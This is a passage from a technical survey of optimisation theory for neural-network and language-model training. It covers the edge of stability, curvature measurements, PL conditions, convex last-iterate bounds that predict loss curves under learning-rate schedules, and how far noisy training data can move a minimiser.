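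Tran and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that analyses based on the descent lemma do not explain practical training. On the parabola $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\eta\lambda=1.5$, a run that starts at 1 moves to $-0.5$, then to $0.25$. Every step overshoots the minimum, so the update correlation is always positive, yet each step cuts the loss by three quarters. The descent lemma covers this case, since it guarantees progress for any $\eta$ below $2/L$. Smoothness rules out a positive update correlation only when $\eta\le1/L$, the step size in most textbook theorems.

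Gradient noise widens the range in which the loss falls even though the update correlation is positive. On a quadratic loss, let $A$ be $\eta$ times the squared gradient norm and $B$ the expected curvature term $s^\top Hs$ for the noisy step $s$. The expected change in the loss is $-A+\tfrac12B$, and the expected update correlation is $-A+B$, so the expected loss falls while the expected correlation is positive whenever $B$ lies between $A$ and $2A$. In the measured runs, curvature cancels much of the progress predicted from the gradient alone, so bounds that treat the curvature term as negligible are unreliable there.

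Randomly scaling each step also removes the curvature term from the accounting of loss changes. Tran and colleagues multiplied each planned step $\Delta_t$ by a random number drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in the loss then exactly equals the expected inner product of $\Delta_t$ with the gradient at the new point. In their GPT-2 runs, the accumulated inner products followed the accumulated loss changes. We can infer little from this about the shape of the GPT-2 loss, because the identity holds for practically any differentiable function. The identity lets some proofs avoid a smoothness constant, but they require a randomised step and reach a weaker conclusion, about gradients averaged over nearby points.

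### The edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues linked smoothness to step size by training neural networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The sharpness rose during training, a trend known as progressive sharpening, until it reached about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It then hovered there for much of the run, a regime they named the edge of stability.

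The value $2/\eta$ is where the descent lemma stops guaranteeing anything. For a general step size the lemma reads

$$F(\theta_{k+1})\le F(\theta_k)-\eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2,$$

and at $L=2/\eta$ the bracket is zero. On a quadratic with any larger curvature, gradient descent swings back and forth across the valley with growing amplitude and diverges. In the networks, the loss did rise on some steps, but over longer stretches it kept falling.

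The two-weight network shows how a run can avoid divergence, because its sharpness, $a^2+b^2$ at a minimiser, varies along the valley of minimisers. With $\eta=0.5$ the threshold is 4. In a run started at $(2.1,0.5)$, close to a minimiser with sharpness 4.6, the product $ab$ swings around 1 with growing amplitude, and the loss climbs from 0.001 to about 0.15 after 11 steps. But each step also multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$, which is furthest below 1 when the swings are large. The weights therefore become more equal, and the run moves along the valley to a flatter part, where the swings die out and it converges to a minimiser with sharpness of about 3.4.

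A quadratic approximation has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot capture this correction. In the toy problem, the sharpness settles below the threshold, but in larger networks progressive sharpening keeps pushing it back up, so it hovers near $2/\eta$.

The PL theorem also stops guaranteeing convergence at the edge of stability, even if the PL ratio is high. For $F(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+0.01y^2)$ with $\eta=2$, which is at the threshold, gradient descent started from $(1,0)$ alternates between $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ forever. The loss never changes, although the PL ratio at both points is 1, a hundred times the function's PL constant. Near the edge, much of the gradient can point along directions in which the iterates oscillate like this, so a large gradient relative to the loss gap does not imply fast progress.

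### Sharpness in language models

Estimating sharpness usually requires many Hessian-vector products, which need second derivatives that common fast implementations of attention do not support. For years, most measurements therefore came from networks with around 10 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid the Hessian by searching along the direction of the next update for the smallest step size, $\eta_c$, that would raise the loss. They double or halve the step size until they have bracketed $\eta_c$, then narrow the bracket by bisection. The critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$. Each measurement after the first takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

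For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient in its direction. It never exceeds the sharpness and can be far smaller. If 99% of the squared gradient lies in directions of curvature 1 and 1% in a direction of curvature 100, the critical sharpness is 1.99 and the sharpness is 100. Critical sharpness therefore shows how far the next step could safely go, but gives only a lower bound on $L$.

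For AdamW the relevant curvature is that of the preconditioned Hessian, in which the optimiser's rescaling of the weights has already been applied. Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold

$$\left(\frac2\eta-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay and $\beta_1$ the momentum parameter. With the common value $\beta_1=0.9$ and negligible weight decay this is $38/\eta$, or about 127,000 for a step size of 0.0003. Momentum averages out some of the back-and-forth motion, so AdamW tolerates 19 times the curvature that the formula $2/\eta$ would allow.

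In GPT-style models that Kalra and colleagues trained, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the step size warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed slightly below the threshold during the constant phase. They then measured critical sharpness on the published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Progressive sharpening continued through pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and the shorter training stage after it, so it is not limited to small networks or full-batch training.

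Using the same line search, Kalra and colleagues moved the weights in the direction of a fine-tuning update and recorded the step size at which the *pretraining* loss began to rise. Including more pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix raised this limit. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were better when fine-tuning went beyond the limit, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were better when it stayed within it.

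### Negative curvature during pretraining

The smallest Hessian eigenvalue gives a direct local test of convexity. The usual shortcut, computing it on one batch, gives values that are too low. Suppose one batch has curvatures 2 and $-1$ in two directions, and another has $-1$ and 2. Each batch has negative curvature in one direction, but their average has curvature 0.5 in both. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias with a version of power iteration that uses a fresh batch at each step. Power iteration finds an extreme eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian.

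The study applied the method to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of GPT-style models, which had 43 million to 787 million weights and were trained with AdamW. Negative curvature appeared throughout, at every model size and under every training schedule tested. After the warm-up phase, its magnitude was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature at the same checkpoint. Both curvatures are eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian with weight decay included, so weight decay at the usual strength does not make these losses locally convex.

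Negative curvature a tenth as large as the sharpness has a large effect on a quadratic approximation. Under gradient descent on a quadratic, an eigenvalue $-\kappa$ multiplies the displacement along its direction by $1+\eta\kappa$ at every step. If the sharpness is at the edge of stability, $2/\eta$, and $\kappa$ is a tenth of it, the factor is 1.2 and the displacement doubles about every four steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but cannot stop it. Real training does not diverge like this, so the quadratic approximation must fail within a few dozen steps. Cai and colleagues call this persistent but relatively small negative curvature the edge of convexity.

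Negative curvature rules out convexity near these checkpoints, but it does not rule out PL, as the example $x^2+3\sin^2x$ showed. The measurements also confirm that the models were not at a minimiser at those checkpoints, because curvature cannot be negative there.

To test for the edge of stability separately, Cai and colleagues first cancel the negative curvature by adding a quadratic penalty just strong enough to raise the lowest eigenvalue to zero. This raises the largest eigenvalue by at most about 10%. They then simulate training on the resulting quadratic model, using the batches of the real run and a range of step sizes. The run is at the edge if the simulation stays bounded at the actual step size but diverges at a slightly larger one. In one example, it stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times. The test also accounts for differences in curvature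 between batches, which sharpness alone does not measure.

Most of the checkpoints that Cai and colleagues show from the constant phase of training are at the edge of stability, but they found that a run can leave it when the step size is cut. A large enough cut raises the stability threshold well above the current sharpness, and the sharpness did not catch up for the rest of the run, though it sometimes did after smaller cuts. Kalra and colleagues saw sharpness rise during step-size decay, which fits this account because sharpness can grow without reaching the new threshold.

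The other way is to use small batches. In the smallest model, the edge of stability took up more of the training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with 256, and below a threshold batch size it disappeared after the early phase. Across five datasets, this threshold was higher where larger batches could be used without harming the final loss. Five datasets are thin evidence, and the runs changed the step size along with the batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size.

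Training behaves differently at very large step sizes. At a peak step size of 0.04, the simulated threshold was on average a tenth of the actual step size. The run did not diverge, but it ended with a higher loss than runs with smaller steps.

Stability theory for quadratics is most likely to describe the last part of pretraining, after the step size has decayed. Even then, it covers only the directions in which the loss curves upward.

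### Measuring the PL ratio

The remaining quantity, the PL ratio, requires no second derivatives, but the gradient norm and loss gap used to compute it are both easy to measure incorrectly.

Noise inflates the gradient norm when it is measured on a batch. If the gradient of a single example has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared norm of the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples is $\|\nabla F\|^2+\sigma^2/B$. With a true squared norm of 0.01, a variance of 10 and batches of 100, the measured value averages 0.11, eleven times the true value. Taking the inner product of the gradients from two independent batches removes this bias, for the same reason that using a fresh batch removes bias from the update correlation.

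Calculating the gap requires $F^*$, which is unknown. A natural substitute is the lowest loss the run reached, but this can make PL appear to hold comfortably for a function that does not satisfy it. For example, the loss $e^{-w}$ has no PL constant. Gradient flow from $w=0$ brings the loss from 1 to 0.01 by time 99, and the true PL ratio, which is half the loss, falls from 0.5 to 0.005. With 0.01 in place of $F^*$, the estimated ratio never drops below 0.02, and it grows without limit towards the end of the run because the estimated gap goes to zero while the gradient does not.

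Other conditions try to describe networks that are too small to interpolate. The $\alpha$-$\beta$-condition, which a NeurIPS paper proposed in 2024, does not need over-parameterisation. It requires constants $\alpha>\beta>0$ such that, for every example $i$,

$$\langle\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\theta-\theta_p\rangle\ge\alpha\,(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_p))-\beta\,(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i^*),$$

where $\theta_p$ is a nearest minimiser of the whole training loss and $\ell_i^*$ is the lowest error possible on example $i$ alone. The paper gives theoretical and empirical examples in which this condition holds and PL does not.

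Averaging over the examples shows where the extra freedom comes from. Let $\delta=F(\theta)-F^*$, and let $\sigma_*$ be the difference between $F^*$ and the average of the $\ell_i^*$, which measures how much the examples conflict. Then

$$\langle\nabla F(\theta),\theta-\theta_p\rangle\ge(\alpha-\beta)\,\delta-\beta\,\sigma_*.$$

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the gap there is at most $\beta\sigma_*/(\alpha-\beta)$. Unlike PL, the condition therefore tolerates saddles and poor local minima, as long as their loss is not too high. Gradient flow started at distance $D$ from the nearest minimiser has an average gap up to time $T$ of at most

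$$\frac{D^2}{2(\alpha-\beta)T}+\frac{\beta\,\sigma_*}{\alpha-\beta},$$

and the second term does not shrink with more training. Under interpolation $\sigma_*$ is zero, so the condition again rules out bad stationary points, and the saddle of the two-weight network violates it.

In language modelling the second term can be large. A model can memorise a single text almost perfectly, so $\ell_i^*$ is close to zero for most texts. If $F^*$ is 2, then $\sigma_*$ is also about 2, and with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ the theorem guarantees only an average loss near 4. To guarantee a loss within 0.1 of the minimum, $\alpha$ must be at least 21 times $\beta$. So finding constants that fit a training run is weak evidence on its own, and the size of $\beta/(\alpha-\beta)$ matters more.

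Measuring a ratio at every step, even perfectly, describes only the path that training took. In the two-weight network, gradient flow from $(1.5,1.5)$ to $(1,1)$ has a PL ratio of at least 2 throughout, but in a ball of radius $R$ around $(1,1)$, the PL constant is only $(\sqrt2-R)^2$, which is 0.17 for $R=1$ and zero once the ball reaches the saddle at the origin. Sampling more points near the path would help in two dimensions, but with billions of weights, a sample can easily miss the few directions in which the ratio falls sharply.

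This matters little for explaining a finished run, since the loss curve already shows how fast the loss fell. It matters when the training data change, because the new run then follows a different path to a different solution. A PL bound on the distance between the two solutions needs a constant that holds on the region containing both.

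## Why formulas from convex theory still predict loss curves

GPT-2's training loss fails the convexity test when measured over a whole run, and GPT-style models show negative curvature throughout pretraining. But a formula proved for convex losses reproduces the loss curves of language models well enough to help set their step sizes. This match is the best evidence for convex theory as a description of training. The formula requires neither a smoothness constant nor a PL constant.

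### The bound for averaged weights

Let $g_t$ be the gradient on the batch drawn at step $t$, with expected value $\nabla F(\theta_t)$, and let $\eta_t$ be the step size. For any reference point $\phi$,

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\phi\|^2=\|\theta_t-\phi\|^2-2\eta_t\langle g_t,\theta_t-\phi\rangle+\eta_t^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

If $F$ is convex, the expected inner product is at least $F(\theta_t)-F(\phi)$. Assume also that the gradients are bounded, so that $\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2\le G^2$. Now add up $T$ steps, drop the final squared distance, which cannot be negative, and divide by twice the summed step sizes. With $D=\|\theta_1-\phi\|$ this gives

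$$\frac{\sum_t\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta_t)-F(\phi)]}{\sum_t\eta_t}\le\frac{D^2}{2\sum_t\eta_t}+\frac{G^2\sum_t\eta_t^2}{2\sum_t\eta_t}.$$

The left side is a weighted average of the loss gaps along the run, and by convexity the loss gap at the averaged weights is no larger. The first term on the right shrinks as the sum of the step sizes grows. The second term is the error from noise and overshooting, and it grows with the step size.

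For a constant step size $\eta$, the right side is $D^2/(2\eta T)+\eta G^2/2$. It is smallest at $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, where it equals $DG/\sqrt T$. With $D=G=1$ and 10,000 steps, the best step size and the guaranteed average gap are both 0.01, and training four times as long halves both.

In practice, people usually keep the last weights of a run rather than the average, and the two can differ greatly. For example, $F(x)=|x|$ has slope $\pm1$ away from zero, so gradient descent from $x=0.05$ with step size 0.1 alternates between $0.05$ and $-0.05$. These two points average to the minimiser, $x=0$, but the loss of the last iterate stays at 0.05 until the step size is cut.

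### The last iterate and the drop in loss

Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, bound the last iterate for an arbitrary step-size schedule. The proof repeats the argument above with each earlier iterate $\theta_k$ as the reference point, which limits how far the later losses can rise above $F(\theta_k)$ on average. Write $S_t=\eta_t+\dots+\eta_T$ for the sum of the step sizes from step $t$ to the end. After some algebra the bound is

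$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta_T)-F(\phi)]\le\frac{D^2}{2S_1}+\frac{G^2}{2}\left(\eta_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_t^2}{S_{t+1}}\right).$$

Each step contributes a term equal to its squared size divided by the sum of the steps still to come. A large step near the end therefore contributes a large term, because little training remains to correct it. With a constant step size $\eta$, the step $j$ places before the last contributes $\eta/j$, and these terms add up to about $\eta\ln T$. If the step size decays linearly to zero from a peak of $\eta$, the squared step and the remaining sum both shrink in proportion to the square of the remaining time. Every step then contributes about $2\eta/T$, so the total has no logarithmic factor.

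Many language-model runs use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the step size constant for most of training and then lowers it to zero in a cooldown. The loss falls slowly until the cooldown starts and then drops sharply, and the bound follows the same pattern. With $D=G=1$, 100,000 steps, a cooldown over the last 20,000 and the best peak step size, which is 0.00163, the bound is 0.0143 when the cooldown starts and 0.0068 when it ends. Without the cooldown, it would have reached only 0.0137.

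The table gives the bound for four schedules with 100,000 steps, ignoring warmup. The cosine row uses an integral that Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) compute in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*.

| Schedule | Best peak step, in units of $D/(G\sqrt T)$ | Bound on the final gap, in units of $DG/\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.28 | 3.62 |
| Constant, then 20% cooldown | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| Cosine decay | 0.97 | 2.06 |
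| Linear decay | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A different argument by Defazio and colleagues halves the last entry, for linear decay, to 1, the same constant that averaging achieves. Linear decay imitates averaging. A gradient from halfway through the run affects half of the points in the average, and linear decay gives it half the weight. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that, for convex objectives made of two parts, no schedule fixed in advance can improve on this leading constant.

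Defazio and colleagues also compared schedules on ten non-convex deep-learning tasks. Linear decay matched or beat cosine decay on all but one, an image classifier. For a small GPT model, test perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) was 20.20 with a constant step, 18.65 with cosine decay and 18.60 with linear decay, the same order as in the table. They note that no theorem of this kind can hold for non-convex losses in general, because it is provably impossible to guarantee a convergence rate for the last iterate.

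### Using the bound to set step sizes

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison with language models in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*. They plotted the bound, with $D$ and $G$ set to 1, beside the loss curves of a Llama-type model with 210 million weights, trained with AdamW for several lengths. The shapes agree for both cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay, including the drop. The bound for averaged weights has no such drop, so the agreement depends on using the last-iterate bound. They found similar agreement for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum.

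The bound also predicts that the best peak step size for cosine decay is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay, and that both fall like $1/\sqrt T$ as the run length $T$ grows. Earlier experiments had found both patterns.

Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose step sizes for models of 124 and 210 million weights. In one experiment, they extended a schedule tuned for 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, multiplying the step size for the added part by 0.525 or 0.375, factors derived from the bound. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old step size. They estimate that the same gain would otherwise have taken 6% to 7% more training.

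The other experiment switched from a 20% cooldown to linear decay over the whole run. $D$ and $G$ are unknown, but they cancel from the predicted ratio of the two best step sizes, which is 1.94 in the table. In sweeps with the 124-million-weight model, the ratio was about 2. Linear decay ended at a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. The gains are small, and each point in the sweep was a single run. The best step size was also estimated by fitting a curve with the same form as the bound, which makes the test a little easier to pass.

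These successes are not evidence for convexity in particular. When Schaipp and colleagues replaced the constant $G$ with gradient norms that shrink over time, the clear drop disappeared. The drop comes from gradients that stay large, and in language-model training batch noise keeps them large. Defazio and colleagues derived customised schedules from the gradient norms of an earlier run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the model fitted every training example and the gradients instead vanished, the resulting schedule raised the step size at the end and made training diverge.

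### Turning the bound into a fitted law

Bu and colleagues treat the bound as an equation. They replace $F(\phi)$, $D$ and $G$ with three free constants, $\tilde L$, $\tilde D$ and $\tilde G$, and fit these to the observed losses. They state that $\tilde D$ and $\tilde G$ no longer represent a distance and a gradient size, and that $\tilde L$ is the loss the run would approach in the limit, not the minimum of the training loss.

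When fitted to half of each run and used to predict the other half, the formula accounted for at least 95% of the variation in loss ($R^2 \geq 0.95$). This held for ResNet-18 on ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, and for GPT-2 with AdamW and a variant of Muon. One schedule raised and lowered the step size in five cycles. This was a demanding test because the same three constants had to fit every cycle, and the predicted loss rose and fell with the step size.

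For the end of a run, the formula simplifies. If the peak step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and the schedule decays suitably, the final loss should be

$$\tilde L+\frac{\tilde Q}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\tilde Q$ is another fitted constant. On GPT-2 models this held from about 2,500 steps onward and extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer. Bu and colleagues also report extrapolation across a factor of 70 in model size, from 0.1 to 7 billion weights. What carries over there is the step size tuned on the small model. $\tilde L$ and $\tilde Q$ depend on the model's size, and the law has no formula for that dependence.

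### What a good fit establishes

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the exponent in $1/\sqrt T$ is correct. Suppose the true loss is $T^{-0.37}$, which tends to zero. Fitting $\tilde L+\tilde Q/\sqrt T$ to the losses at five logarithmically spaced training lengths over a tenfold range gives an $R^2$ of 0.998 despite the wrong exponent. The fitted limit $\tilde L$ is 0.17 of the shortest run's loss instead of zero.

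The same thing happens with real data. Bu and colleagues fit $1/\sqrt T$ to the published training runs of the Chinchilla language models and get an $R^2$ of at least 0.978 at every model size. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same runs with an exponent of 0.37 on the number of training tokens. For a model with 2 billion weights, the limiting loss is 2.18 in the first fit and about 2.10 in the second. Both formulas describe the runs well but give different limits, so the fitted limit cannot be used to measure $F^*$.

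The convex theorem only gives an upper bound on the loss, so using it to predict the loss requires a further assumption. For example, noiseless gradient descent with step size 1 minimizes the convex loss $\tfrac12x^2$ in one step, which puts the loss far below any bound of order $1/\sqrt T$. If training losses track the formula, they behave like the convex problems on which the bound is nearly tight, and this needs an explanation other than convexity.

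The free constants can also hide a failure of convexity. A convexity ratio of 0.1 makes the bound for averaged weights ten times larger, but multiplying $\tilde D^2$ and $\tilde G^2$ by ten accounts for the whole increase, so the fit is just as good.

The proof needs much less than convexity everywhere, as Bu and colleagues point out. It is enough that

$$F(\theta_t)-F(\theta_k)\le\langle\nabla F(\theta_t),\theta_t-\theta_k\rangle$$

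for every pair of iterates with $k<t$, and that the same inequality holds with the reference point $\phi$ in place of $\theta_k$. In fact the proof uses only weighted sums of these inequalities, so some of them can fail. Negative curvature does no harm in directions the run hardly moves in. This weaker premise might well hold for runs on a non-convex loss, but a good fit does not confirm it. One has to measure the inner products, and for GPT-2 the sum came out negative when the reference point was the end of another run. Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for why the convex theory matches so well.

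### Valleys and time averages

One possible explanation is that the loss resembles a valley with steep walls and a gently falling floor. A two-weight version is

$$F(x,y)=\tfrac12\lambda x^2-y,$$

with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the $x$ component of the gradient. The weight $y$ advances by the step size at every step, so progress along the floor equals the sum of the step sizes. Across the valley, the noise keeps $x$ bouncing between the walls, which adds about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss however steep the walls are. A large step size makes fast progress but hides some of it. When the step size decays, the bouncing stops and the loss drops.

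Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that pretraining losses have this shape, and they call its floor the river. They prove that, under this assumption, the loss splits into a part that depends on progress along the river and a part proportional to the current step size. The proof for noisy gradients assumes a straight river and no noise along it.

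They also suggest that uncertain predictions form the valley's steep walls and near-certain facts form its floor. In their toy language, a model learns how common each first name is in each city. For a city whose names have frequencies $p_j$, the total curvature at the solution is $1-\sum_jp_j^2$. This is 0.5 for a city with two equally common names and about 0.02 for a city where 99% of people share one name.

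A loss with a valley can still be convex. The losses in the two-weight example and the toy language are both convex, although the first has no minimiser. The two explanations conflict only if the valley floor bends, because a straight line between two distant points on a bent floor can cross a wall, where the loss is higher than at either point, and convexity rules that out.

Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, taken at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant step size, the loss dipped between the two checkpoints, as it would across a valley. When the step size decayed between them, the loss fell steadily from the first to the second. Both results fit a valley, but a convex loss could produce them too. A line between checkpoints much further apart would be more informative, because a loss that was higher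 in the middle than at both ends would rule out convexity but not a bent valley.

A sudden cut in the step size also distinguishes the convex bound from the valley model. Suppose a run takes 10,000 steps at a constant size $\eta$ and then continues at $\eta/10$. In units of $\eta G^2/2$, the noise term of the convex bound is 10.8 at the cut and falls to 7.6 after 100 further steps, 5.5 after 1,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. In a valley whose walls all have the same steepness, the excess loss instead decays exponentially to its new level, and after that only progress along the floor lowers the loss.

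Schaipp and colleagues cut the learning rate less sharply when they extended their runs. The loss dropped immediately, as the bound predicts, but then fell more slowly than predicted. This looks more like the behavior expected in a valley-shaped loss landscape, though the two explanations would be harder to tell apart if the valley's walls varied widely in steepness.

A third account follows the average of the weights over many steps. Write the weights as $\bar\theta+\xi$, where $\xi$ oscillates around zero with covariance $\Sigma$. To second order, the average loss is

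$$F(\bar\theta)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at $\bar\theta$. The second term is the excess that disappears in a cooldown. The oscillation also pushes the average towards flatter regions, where this term is smaller, as happened in the two-weight network at the edge of stability.

The oscillation here need not come from batch noise, since gradient descent at the edge of stability oscillates even on the full dataset. Larger batches would help separate the causes, because at a fixed step size the noise part of the excess is inversely proportional to the batch size, while oscillation caused by instability remains. However, a drop without noise would not rule out convexity, because Schaipp and colleagues also observed one when they ran noiseless gradient descent on a two-dimensional convex function with kinks.

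Averaging the weights from the constant phase is even less useful for telling the explanations apart, because they all predict that it recovers much of the drop in loss without a cooldown. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a constant step size with suitable averaging beat cosine decay.

### Minimisers and noisy data

The formula depends on losses and gradients only at the points a run visits. Suppose a run on $F(x)=|x|$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. If we change the loss outside that interval so that its minimum is $-5$ at $x=10$, the run and all the fitted constants stay the same. The inequalities along the path still hold with zero as the reference point, but the run ends far from the new minimiser. A formula that predicts the loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee that training has found a minimiser, or even a loss close to the minimum.

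The formula also gives no guarantee about the quality of the data. Bu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for up to 820 passes through the data. After about 50 passes, the test loss no longer followed the $1/\sqrt T$ law, but the training loss still did. If some labels change, one can refit the constants, but the formula does not predict how the constants will change.

Even if the loss is convex with bounded gradients, a small change to it can move its minimiser a long way. For example, $F(x)=\max(|x|-1,0)$ is zero everywhere between $-1$ and 1. Adding $\delta x$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 makes $-1$ the only minimiser, and adding $-\delta x$ makes it 1. The two minimisers are two units apart however small $\delta$ is, while the step-size bound is almost the same for both losses. Limiting the movement requires knowing how fast the loss grows away from its minimisers, which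 neither convexity nor bounded gradients provides.

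## How far noisy data can move a minimiser

A perturbation bound limits how far the minimiser, or its loss, can move when the training data change. The PL inequality provides such a bound because a small gradient implies a loss close to its minimum, and quadratic growth then implies that a minimiser is nearby. Both steps divide by the PL constant $\mu$, so when $\mu$ is small the bound still holds but can be too loose to be useful.

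### From a gradient error to a distance

Let $F$ be the training loss on clean data and $G$ the training loss on a noisy version of the same data. Suppose that training on the noisy data ends at a stationary point $\hat\theta$ of $G$, and that the two gradients differ by at most $\delta$ there. Since $\nabla G(\hat\theta)=0$,

$$\|\nabla F(\hat\theta)\|=\|\nabla F(\hat\theta)-\nabla G(\hat\theta)\|\le\delta.$$

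The PL inequality for the clean loss limits the excess clean loss:

$$F(\hat\theta)-F^*\le\frac{\|\nabla F(\hat\theta)\|^2}{2\mu}\le\frac{\delta^2}{2\mu}.$$

Quadratic growth limits the distance to the nearest clean minimiser $\hat\theta_p$:

$$\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_p\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,(F(\hat\theta)-F^*)}{\mu}}\le\frac{\delta}{\mu}.$$

The argument assumes almost nothing about the noisy loss $G$, which may be non-convex and may even have a saddle at $\hat\theta$. Only $F$ has to satisfy PL, which helps because a sum of PL functions need not be PL.

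With $\delta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the excess loss is at most 0.5 and the distance at most 10. With $\mu=10^{-4}$, the bounds rise to 50 and 1,000. A language model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a cross-entropy of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8, so an excess-loss bound of 50 doesn't rule out a noisy model that is far worse than uniform guessing.

No better bound exists under these premises. Take $F(x)=\tfrac12\mu x^2$ and let the noise add $-\delta x$ to the loss. The minimiser moves from 0 to exactly $\delta/\mu$, where the clean loss is $\delta^2/(2\mu)$. In more dimensions, this worst case requires the gradient error to point in the flattest direction. For $F(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+0.01y^2)$, a gradient error of 0.1 along $y$ moves the minimiser by 10 and raises the clean loss by 0.5. The same error along $x$ moves it by 0.1 and raises the clean loss by 0.005. Influence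 functions estimate how a particular change in the data moves the minimiser, using the whole Hessian instead of $\mu$.

The same reasoning works with the weaker gradient inequalities. If $\|\nabla F\|\ge\alpha(F-F^*)$ for an increasing function $\alpha$, the excess loss is at most $\alpha^{-1}(\delta)$. In *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example $\tfrac14x^4$, which is too flat at zero to satisfy PL. Adding $-\delta x$ moves its minimiser to $\delta^{1/3}$, so a gradient error of 0.001 moves it by 0.1.

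### From the contamination rate to the gradient error

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is wrong. The other examples contribute equally to both losses, so only the wrong ones appear in the difference of the gradients:

$$\nabla G(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\left(\nabla\tilde\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\right),$$

where $\tilde\ell_i$ is the error on the altered example and $\ell_i$ the error on the original. If no single example has a gradient longer than $B$, each term has length at most $2B$, and

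$$\delta\le2\varepsilon B,\qquad F(\hat\theta)-F^*\le\frac{2\varepsilon^2B^2}{\mu},\qquad\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_p\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon B}{\mu}.$$

With $B=1$, a contamination rate of 5% gives the $\delta=0.1$ used above. Halving the rate halves the distance bound and quarters the bound on the loss.

The constant is smaller if the wrong examples are added to the clean ones instead of replacing them. The noisy loss is then $(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon H$, where $H$ is the average error on the wrong examples. At a stationary point the gradients of the two terms cancel, which gives $\|\nabla F\|\le\varepsilon B/(1-\varepsilon)$. With 5% contamination and $B=1$, this bound is 0.053, about half the previous value.

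The gradient bound $B$ is a strong assumption. The clean gradient is an average of single-example gradients, so its norm is also at most $B$, and PL then limits the gap $F-F^*$ to $B^2/(2\mu)$ wherever $B$ applies. A loss that grows without limit can therefore satisfy both conditions only on a bounded region. The perturbation bound is $(2\varepsilon)^2$ times this limit. With $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the two conditions alone limit the gap to 50, and the perturbation bound at 5% contamination is 0.5.

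For cross-entropy, the derivative of the error with respect to the model's output scores has length at most $\sqrt2$, however wrong the label is. But the derivative of those scores with respect to the weights has no general limit, so $B$, like $\mu$, has to come from a proof or a measurement for the particular network.

### One minimiser or many

Strong convexity gives the same distance $\delta/\mu$, but for a specific pair of points. It implies

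$$\langle\nabla F(\hat\theta)-\nabla F(\theta^*),\hat\theta-\theta^*\rangle\ge\mu\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2,$$

and since $\nabla F(\theta^*)=0$, the left side is at most $\delta\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$. So the noisy solution lies within $\delta/\mu$ of the only clean minimiser. Under PL it lies within $\delta/\mu$ of *some* clean minimiser, which may be far from the one that training on clean data would have found.

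A linear model with two weights predicts $ax_1+bx_2$, and every clean example has input $(1,1)$ and target 1. The clean loss is again $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, with PL constant 2, and gradient descent from zero weights ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If one example in a million instead has input $(1,0)$ and target 5, the only minimiser of the noisy loss is $(5,-4)$, where every example has zero error. This point is also a clean minimiser, so its excess clean loss and its distance to the nearest clean minimiser are both zero. Both PL bounds hold, but the solution has moved about 6.4 from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the prediction for the input $(1,0)$ has changed from 0.5 to 5.

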